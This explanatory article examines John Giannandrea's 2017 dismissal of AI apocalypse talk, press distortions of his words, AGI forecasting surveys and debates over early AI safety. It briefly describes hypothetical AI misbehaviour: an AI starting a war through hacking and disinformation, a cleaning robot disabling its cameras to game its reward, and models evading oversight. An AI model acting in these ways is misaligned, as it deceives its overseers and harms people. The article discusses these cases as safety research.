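# John Giannandrea on general AI hype and the "AI apocalypse" at TechCrunch Disrupt 2017

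## What Giannandrea said in September 2017 and how it was reported

On 19 September 2017 John Giannandrea, then Google's head of search and artificial intelligence (AI), said at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco, that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". He criticized the "unwarranted hype" around AI and called some of the talk about superhuman machines "borderline irresponsible". He did not name Elon Musk, but journalists took his remarks as an answer to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had been warning that summer that AI could end civilization.

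Giannandrea, a Scot from Bridge of Allan, had by then worked for more than two decades on making computers understand people. *Meet Google's artificial intelligence chief* (Rao, 2015) traced his career from an early personal assistant at General Magic, a 1990s Apple spin-off, through the browser company Netscape and the voice-recognition start-up Tellme, which he co-founded. In 2005 he founded Metaweb, which catalogued the connections between things in the world as well as between words. After Google bought Metaweb in 2010, he led work there on Knowledge Graph, the system behind the box of facts beside Google's search results, and later ran machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns a task from data. In February 2016 he replaced Amit Singhal as head of search, and Google folded its research division into the search business, according to *Google's new head of search is an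 AI research leader* (Engadget, 2016).

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, though definitions vary. Giannandrea distanced himself from the term with the phrase "as some people call it." Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Existential risk" is the sober term for what Giannandrea called the apocalypse, and means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

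### Musk and Zuckerberg in the summer of 2017

The argument Giannandrea joined was already some years old. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that November Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had him to dinner in Palo Alto so that Facebook's researchers could talk him out of this view. Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that they failed, based on the recollection of Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab, who was there.

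The quarrel became public in July 2017. On the 15th, Musk told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", a danger on a different scale from plane crashes or bad food. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, also reported that Musk demanded early action from regulators and described a scenario in which an AI uses hacking and disinformation to start a war and raise the value of defence investments. Some of the politicians present doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017).

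Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg took questions on a live Facebook broadcast while smoking meat in his backyard (Lui, 2017). CTV News reported that a viewer asked specifically about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg replied that he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". On Tuesday, Musk answered on Twitter, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned a Facebook AI paper that had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Fortune (2017) took this as a retort.

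Musk kept warning about AI through August. On Friday the 11th, while Kim Jong Un was threatening a missile strike on Guam, he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", above a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win". Segarra (2017) reproduced the tweet in *Elon Musk*. According to GeekWire, the remark came in a run of tweets that evening celebrating a win at the video game Dota 2 by a bot from OpenAI, the research lab he had helped to found. Later that month he and 115 other technology leaders signed a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons.

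On 4 September, Musk posted the tweet that most of the coverage of Giannandrea would draw on. Vladimir Putin had said that whichever country led in AI would rule the world. Musk responded that competition between nations for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo", and added that an AI might start the war itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). He wrote the same morning that North Korea "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk", as quoted in the news story *Elon Musk predicts World War III*.

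Musk was warning about several dangers here. Autonomous weapons and an arms race between governments don't require general AI. A machine deciding on its own to start a war is much closer to what Giannandrea had in mind when he spoke fifteen days later.

### The interview with Frederic Lardinois

Giannandrea spoke with Frederic Lardinois of TechCrunch for 21 minutes. They discussed the uses and limits of machine learning and what insideHPC's *Making Computers Smarter with Google’s AI chief John Giannandrea* called the AI "hype/worry cycle". The longest transcribed excerpt appeared after Apple hired him in 2018. MacDailyNews' *21 minutes with the Apple’s new Head of Machine Learning* (2018) credited the transcription to the journalist Philip Elmer-DeWitt. *Meet Apple’s new SVP for ML and AI (video)*, bylined Peters, carried a fuller version.

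Giannandrea said there that computers are "incredibly powerful, but they're also pretty dumb". He called himself a fan of Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, and took from him the idea that technology "should augment the human intellect, not replace it". He expected machine learning to "revolutionize many industries" and was excited by the progress, which he described as practical and applied. Google was building tools, such as its search engine, that make users more productive. According to Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, he found the term "artificial intelligence" too broad and preferred "machine intelligence".

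In 2015 Giannandrea had told Rao that computers were "remarkably dumb" and that "a computer is like a 4-year-old child". Someone put this line to him at Disrupt, according to IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned*, which credited TechCrunch's account. He withdrew the comparison and rated computers lower: "They're not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child." Between the two remarks, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind lab, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The win didn't raise his estimate because he was measuring breadth, and a program that only plays Go is narrower than a child, however well it plays.

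Giannandrea's sharpest words were about what he called the "leap" to the idea that somebody will produce a superhuman intelligence and then "all these ethical issues" will follow. Manning printed the fullest version of the sentence in *Google's A.I. Chief Claps Back at Elon Musk's A.I. Doomsday Predictions*. Giannandrea said the leap was "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" because "people who don't understand the technology get very concerned" and stop looking at the benefits. Most outlets cut the sentence at "irresponsible" and so left out his reason, which was the effect of such talk on the lay public.

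Giannandrea told the audience that powerful technologies "have unintended consequences and can be used for good and evil". Manning took this to mean that any ethical problems would come from the people operating the systems, though "unintended consequences" covers more than misuse. The Daily Caller News Foundation also reported that he acknowledged Google cared about the safety and ethics of AI.

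Giannandrea claimed both that nothing in 2017 showed general AI to be close and that public talk of superhuman AI and its dangers was unwarranted and borderline irresponsible. A person can hold one of these views without the other. Within Google, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, more or less accepted only the first. He told Metz in 2018 that the threat had not arrived, that Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme, and that researchers should use the years before it arrived to prepare.

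### How the wording changed in print

How far Giannandrea's remarks supported either claim depends on the report. In the transcribed excerpt, he objects to people who are "unreasonably concerned about the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence", then says, "I just see no evidence that we're on the cusp of this." Teslarati and HotHardware's *Google’s AI Chief Isn’t Buying Elon Musk’s Skynet Rise Of The Machines* instead quoted him on people "unreasonably concerned around the rise of general AI", and neither included the sentence about the cusp. In the first wording, he objects to a worry about timing, which he could answer by pointing to the state of the technology. The second is much broader, because it covers worry about general AI arising at any date, and calling that unreasonable dismisses the whole subject.

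He may have made the point twice in slightly different words. But the transcriber was working from the video, and the sentence about the cusp makes sense only after a remark about timing, so the narrower wording is the better guide to what he meant.

Teslarati's report also includes a passage that makes Giannandrea sound milder. After the line about the apocalypse, it quotes him calling the subject "perfectly reasonable to discuss" and objecting to "the belief that it's inevitable". He adds that better machine intelligence "need not be scary" because "it can augment us". Teslarati says he made these remarks at Disrupt on the Tuesday, but Fortune, Inverse, IBTimes UK and HotHardware reported nothing like them. After the apocalypse line, IBTimes UK and HotHardware instead quoted him objecting to "the hype and soundbites that some people are making". The passage does fit Giannandrea. Augmenting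 people is Engelbart's idea again, and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had conceded in a 2016 article that doomsday scenarios were "worth thoughtful consideration", as Crowe (2016) noted in *Google*. Still, Teslarati is the only source for it. If Giannandrea did say it, he objected to confident predictions of an apocalypse but not to discussing the possibility.

Other reports, by contrast, made his remark harsher. Rivett (2020), in *Google's Head of AI criticises Elon Musk's 'AI apocalypse soundbites'*, a trade magazine article that presents the conference as recent news despite its 2020 date, dropped "borderline" from the direct quotation. Rivett also changed the target of the criticism. Giannandrea had called a leap in other people's talk borderline irresponsible, but Rivett has him calling "the idea" of building a superhuman intelligence that raises ethical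 issues "unwarranted and irresponsible". The Daily Caller News Foundation also dropped "borderline" in its opening line, but quoted him accurately further down.

Several outlets misreported Giannandrea's comparison of AI to a four-year-old. Huddleston (2017), in *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*, wrote for Fortune that he had compared AI systems to a preschooler, then quoted the sentence in which he ranked them below one. Axios' *Google AI chief* (2017) led with the claim that computers "aren't as smart as children", though his comparison was about general-purpose ability. By 25 September, ProPakistani's *Google’s AI Head Thinks Doomsday Scenarios About AI Are Stupid* (2017) had turned the remark into one about consciousness, which no other account has him discussing. Its headline also included "stupid", a word he does not seem to have used. Ibarrola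 (2017), in *Google executive downplays AI’s possible threat to mankind*, quoted him as calling most AI "dumber than you think", which may be a garbled version of "pretty dumb".

### The press reaction

Mark Bergen of Bloomberg presented the remarks as criticism of Musk in a story published the same day. He called Musk "the most-famous Cassandra of artificial intelligence", cited his tweet about a third world war, and wrote that Giannandrea had taken "one of the clearest shots at Musk" while "carefully leaving him unnamed". The story spread widely under headlines that named Musk. The Star syndicated it as *Google’s AI boss blasts Musk’s scare tactics on machine takeover* (2017), and Slashdot readers discussed it at length under *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*.

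Manning was careful to say that Giannandrea had singled nobody out, and then pointed to Musk's speech to the governors. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that he was "likely" referring to Musk and "perhaps" to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had also said that AI could end the human race. Musk produced more sound bites on the subject in 2017 than anyone else, so the guess was a good one. But readers who saw the remarks under Musk's name would naturally take them as a reply to everything he had said, including his comments on the arms race, when Giannandrea was complaining about the leap to superhuman intelligence.

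Huddleston put Giannandrea on Zuckerberg's side of the summer quarrel with Musk, and Giannandrea's "borderline irresponsible" in September does resemble Zuckerberg's "pretty irresponsible" in July. But Huddleston reversed the order of the July exchange, putting Musk's jibe about Zuckerberg's limited understanding first. Zuckerberg used the word "irresponsible" in answer to a question about Musk's warnings, before Musk had said anything about him.

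Some people questioned Giannandrea's motives. Manning observed that Google had invested heavily in machine learning, so it made sense that Giannandrea would rather talk about its uses than about what could go wrong. One Slashdot reader wrote more bluntly that Giannandrea's career depended on giving this answer. Crowe had said much the same of Schmidt a year earlier, under a heading about how much Google had to gain from AI. KPBS noted that critics of Musk, who was on the other side of the debate, thought he was polishing his brand. Giannandrea's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, but it doesn't settle whether they were true.

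Several Slashdot readers also thought Musk was unqualified to speak. Another replied that nobody was an expert on general AI, because it did not exist, and that asking an AI researcher about its dangers was like asking a physicist in 1900 about a bomb that could destroy a city.

Manning expected Musk to be drafting a tweet in response. None of the coverage mentions one, although Musk had answered Zuckerberg within two days. Nine months later, Metz retraced the whole feud without mentioning Giannandrea.

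## Whether general AI was close

Giannandrea made his claim about timing in one sentence of the transcript that Peters published: "I just see no evidence that we're on the cusp of this." By "this" he meant artificial general intelligence. He didn't say how many years "on the cusp" covers, and he was describing the evidence he saw in 2017, which is a more modest claim than a forecast.

Giannandrea's claim that AGI wasn't arriving soon is different from the claim that it is impossible, which is about what machines could ever do, or that it is avoidable, which also depends on whether people keep trying to build it. Someone certain that AGI would arrive one day could still have agreed with him about the timing. If Teslarati quoted him correctly, he also objected to "the belief that it's inevitable", but no report describes him as calling AGI impossible.

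### Narrow systems and Rodney Brooks

Giannandrea had good grounds for doubting that general AI was close. The programs of 2017 could label photographs, transcribe speech and play Go, but engineers had built each one for a single task. In September, the month Giannandrea spoke, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had run MIT's main AI laboratory, wrote an essay listing seven mistakes that people make when they predict the future of AI (Brooks, 2017). The most relevant here is confusing performance with competence.

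When a person does one thing well, we guess what else they can do, and we are usually right. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, whether you can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any of those questions, because they only labelled images. Brooks thought that when people heard a machine had performed a task, they assumed it had all the knowledge a person would need to do the same. Similarly, a good human Go player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but AlphaGo could not.

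Brooks also warned against extrapolating from recent progress. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the gains, had taken thirty years to develop, and nobody had predicted its success. He called it "an isolated event" and said that no law governs how often such events happen. This is a sound reason not to expect another breakthrough on schedule, but it also gives reason to doubt his confidence that AGI, though possible in principle, was "far, far further away" than many pundits said.

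### What AI researchers expected

Giannandrea roughly agreed with his field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Opinions varied widely. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

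One chance in ten by 2025 is hardly a cusp. Still, it is more than Giannandrea's "no evidence" would lead a listener to expect.

The same researchers were fairly hopeful about the result. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI could be dangerous. Seventy percent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

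Other surveys allow a comparison over time. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey's questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

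| Survey year | Source | What counted as human-level AI | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | As in 2016 | 2060 |
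| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The date barely moved for six years and then jumped forward by thirteen in a little over one. ChatGPT came out in between.

These dates are uncertain, partly because the answers depended on how the question was asked. In each round, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The two dates should be almost the same, yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the date for tasks. People asked for the year in which the odds of human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for the odds for particular years put it 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors* warned against treating such predictions as a reliable guide, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the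 field, adds that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be overrepresented in these surveys.

The risk figures have held steadier. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace reports that the median chance of extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in every round. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that some told respondents to assume that human-level AI would eventually exist. Grace's best evidence against bias is that people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take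 the survey, but it doesn't answer Dietterich, because someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster if human-level AI is built, but doubts that it will be, would put the overall chance lower.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

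### Yudkowsky's objection

In October 2017, a month after the interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked this way of judging how close AGI is. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI and gave five reasons for not waiting for one.

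He began with an analogy from Russell. If we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. Similarly, even if general AI is not close, there may be work to do now.

Yudkowsky argued that a technology feels far away until you know how to build it, so it feels as distant two years before the breakthrough as it does fifty years before. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also cited Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

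His third reason was that the people who know most determine when a breakthrough happens, so an average expert's knowledge is little help in predicting the date. His fourth was that tools improve. Ernest Rutherford called energy from the atom "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow work done by hand, and Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were likewise judging the future by how hard their jobs were now. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

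Finally, he doubted that the experts had thought about it much. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named high scores on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then got 50% to 60% of these right, and within months one paper reported about 70%.

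The point about average experts applies least to Giannandrea, because he ran AI at one of the leading companies, though Fermi was also at the front of his field. Yudkowsky also listed the usual reasons that heads of AI labs gave for thinking AGI was distant. One was that they worked with AI every day and saw how stupid it still was, and Giannandrea's "pretty dumb" remark fits this exactly.

Yudkowsky's examples all come from technologies that did arrive, but he admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades away, and had been right. This helps his case, because a sign is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely to appear when AGI is near than when it is far off. If experts feel the same way in both situations, their feeling should hardly change anyone's estimate of how close AGI is. In that case, seeing no evidence that AGI was close gave Giannandrea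 little reason to think it was distant, and gave Musk no reason to think it was close.

One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence. Another compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. By that analogy, Giannandrea could have reasoned well even if general AI was about to arrive.

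Evidence that could count either way has to come from predictions that can fail, and Yudkowsky's two-year question is a good way to get them. If experts name things that AI won't do soon, and AI keeps not doing them, then the experts understand the field well enough for their longer forecasts to deserve some trust. Respondents to the 2016 survey also made predictions of this kind when they dated 32 specific milestones. At first, changes in these forecasts favoured the sceptics. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 than researchers had in 2016.

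### From the transformer to the proofs of 2026

In June 2017, three months before the interview, researchers at Google published a design called the transformer. It is now the basis of large language models, which are trained on a very large scale to predict text and which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, so information about the first words could be lost by the end. A transformer processes the whole passage together. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from those words in proportion, a step called attention. To interpret "it" correctly in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the model needs to give "trophy" more weight than "suitcase". The model repeats this step through many layers, refining the result each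 time. Because a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, engineers can split the work among many processors and train on far more text than before.

"Attention Is All You Need", published in June 2017 by researchers at Giannandrea's own company, Google, presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate. Readers that summer had little reason to see more in it, though in hindsight it was the year's best sign that more general systems were coming. The transformer is a good example of Yudkowsky's point that people living through such a period don't know which signs are which.

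Brooks correctly wrote that no program in 2017 could understand one page of code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate.

AI's progress in mathematics was the bigger surprise. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, and about 43 to routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the survey's latest round, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium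 Prize problems. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of those, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, was one of the few people who foresaw it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

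Some forecasters did better on other measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. So people with short timelines were not simply overestimating progress, at least for the year ahead.

Giannandrea's doubt that general AI was close has held up. ChatGPT came five years later and the great run of proofs nine years later, and neither is what he meant by AGI. His remark looks weaker as a guide to how fast AI would progress, and anyone who took "no evidence" to mean there was nothing to prepare for in the next decade was wrong.

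Experts still disagree about how close AGI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The survey ended before the Navier–Stokes result. The panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, and if Yudkowsky is right that there is no fire alarm for AGI, they will agree late.

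In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much faster progress. In November they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They had just raised their estimates because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky asked for, because it measures the process that is supposed to lead to AGI. But it is a single estimate with a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and an AI could be excellent at AI research without being able to do everything.

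Musk has done worse than Giannandrea when he has named a year. He forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as a miss. He gave no year in his best-known warnings from the summer of 2017, so nobody can score them for timing. The same is true of Giannandrea's claim, since "cusp" doesn't specify a date.

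### What "general purpose" means

Giannandrea was plainly right to rank a four-year-old above computers at handling new situations. A child that age knows very little but can apply that knowledge to a new game, an unfamiliar kitchen or an unexpected question. As Brooks pointed out, an AI system in 2017 needed engineers to prepare its data, and often to redesign the system, before it could take on something new.

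Brooks's Frisbee questions are a decent test of whether a system understands a photo as well as a preschooler does. A four-year-old could answer most of them, while a 2017 image labeller could answer none. A current chatbot can look at the photo, answer them all, and then translate the answers or help with a proof, without anyone rebuilding it for each task. That is much closer to what Giannandrea meant by general purpose than any system he had in 2017.

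Such a system may still be unable to do everything a small child can. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines visual reasoning that doesn't depend on language, where young children are the natural comparison. A model that has learned mostly from text could be brilliant at algebra and poor at a picture puzzle, because its abilities need not develop in the same order as a child's. Brooks's warning applies in both directions here, since a model that produces a correct proof may still fail the puzzle, and the proof is still correct if it does.

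Whether a gap like that would rule out AGI depends on the definition. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, so a machine would fall short if people still did better on a single preschool puzzle. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine could meet that definition and still lose to a four-year-old at a picture puzzle, because very few jobs involve solving them.

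## Whether talk of an AI apocalypse was irresponsible

Giannandrea never laid out his full case against the doomsayers, but his remarks that autumn amount to an argument that superhuman AI isn't near, so the ethical problems it would bring aren't real yet. On this argument, raising those problems alarms people who don't understand the technology and distracts them from its benefits and from the harms AI is already causing, so anyone who spreads such alarm is being "borderline irresponsible".

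The weak point in the argument is the step from "not near" to "not yet a problem". That step holds only if people can wait until the danger is close and still deal with it in time, and Musk thought they couldn't.

### Musk's case for acting early

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. This is tolerable for cars and aircraft because people can change the rules before the next crash. They couldn't do that if the first serious AI accident ended civilization. Musk told US governors in July 2017 that AI was different. "By the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late," he said, according to NPR.

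Giannandrea and Musk could have agreed on when dangerous AI would arrive and still disagreed about whether to start preparing, because that also depends on how long the necessary laws and safety methods take to develop. If dangerous AI is thirty years away and these precautions take five years, work can wait another twenty-five years, but if they take forty, it should have started ten years ago. Neither man offered an estimate of how long the precautions would take.

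The governors who doubted it was wise to regulate an unfinished technology had a point, since nobody in 2017 could have written sensible rules for ChatGPT. But as a first step, Musk proposed only that government gain "insight" into the state of research, and it's hard to see the harm in that. He was less restrained when he said that the public would be "extremely afraid" once they knew more, and that they should be. Giannandrea was objecting to this kind of talk.

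That December the roboticist David Hanson sided with Musk and applied Giannandrea's word to the opposite view. He told Fortune (2017) that it was "not responsible" to demand proof that we are doomed before taking action.

### "The real safety question"

Giannandrea did think AI had a safety problem. Around the time of a Google conference on people and AI that autumn, he told Will Knight, for the MIT Technology Review article *Forget Killer Robots*, that "the real safety question" was bias: "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased."

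If a company's managers have spent years turning down good female applicants, a program trained on their decisions will probably do the same. It may do so even if its data omits the applicants' sex, because other details on a CV can reveal it.

Knight's example was COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Some judges used it when deciding on parole. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants in Florida were far more likely than white ones to get a risk score that was too high (Mitchell, 2018, *Biased Data the Real Danger of AI*). Northpointe disputed this finding but refused to reveal its algorithm, which it called proprietary.

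Giannandrea wanted developers to be open about their training data, and said he wouldn't trust a "black box" system for medical decisions. Knight pointed out that openness might not be enough, since many of the most powerful methods are too complex for anyone to follow. Knight also noted that Google was selling machine learning to businesses with little expertise in it, which gave Giannandrea a good reason to bring up bias.

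Giannandrea was milder about superintelligence than he had been at Disrupt. He understood why people were concerned, but thought the subject had received "way too much airtime" and saw "no technological basis as to why this is imminent". His complaint that the subject got disproportionate attention is much easier to defend than a charge of irresponsibility, since courts were using COMPAS in 2017 and superintelligence did not exist.

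Still, the questions of bias and superintelligence are closely related, so calling bias the "real" one wrongly suggests that the other is fake. The hiring program does what it learned from its data, which isn't what the employer wanted. People who worry about superintelligence fear the same kind of mismatch in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

### Whether distant dangers can wait

AI researchers had already argued about this in 2016. That March, the main American association for AI research asked 193 of its fellows when they expected superintelligence, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni took this as evidence that few experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat.

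The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people giving warnings, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had treated anything over 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that logic, Dafoe and Russell wrote, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

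Dafoe and Russell also responded to the complaint, which Giannandrea made a year later, that people who talk about risks forget the benefits. They argued that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down aren't overlooking cheap electricity, since someone has to study meltdowns for the public to have that electricity safely.

In response, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about risk should rest on data. He didn't defend the idea that people can wait to address a danger more than 25 years away, and he said "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

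Etzioni later supplied the missing defence. He listed warning signs that would precede human-level AI, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could solve Winograd schemas, and argued that once one of these appeared there would be ample time to design reliable off-switches. Giannandrea's argument also depends on this assumption, which is a guess. AI mastered Winograd schemas within a few years, and developers are still working out how to stop a model from evading oversight.

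The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, send many healthy people for heart tests because missing one heart attack is so dangerous. Price estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. The median AI researcher in the surveys put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, which is 500,000 times that limit.

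One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those figures are opinions, though, and nobody can check them against past cases the way an airline can check its own. Price called the journal *Nature* "little short of reckless" for dismissing such fears in 2023, and his argument does show that a dismissal needs much better support than "I see no evidence". But it doesn't follow that frightening the public is a good way to reduce the risk, or that a low bar for taking a danger seriously excuses exaggerating it.

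Some of Google's own researchers had found another way to approach the subject a year before Giannandrea spoke. Three of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI labs. They described five ways that a machine learning system could cause harm its designers never intended, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess.
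- It switches off its own cameras, because it gets its reward when it sees no mess.
- It throws out something valuable, because checking with people about every object would take too long.
- It experiments with a wet mop and puts it in an electrical socket.
- It takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

None of these problems requires superintelligence, and researchers could start experiments on them at once. Amodei and colleagues partly shared Giannandrea's concern, since they thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. But they also expected these problems to matter more as AI became more capable. If they were right, some of the problems he put off until after superhuman intelligence could already be researched in 2016.

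### Whether the warnings distracted people

At Disrupt, Giannandrea worried that fear would make people lose sight of AI's benefits. The following January, a commentary in Fortune (2018) argued that *Terminator* scenarios "distract us from addressing the immediate threats posed by AI", above all bias. This version of the argument has since become the more common one.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, another's as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation,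 and the third's as a benefit. A control group saw no headlines. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

The doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, that worry rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about doomsday rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. That could have been the distraction effect, but there was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

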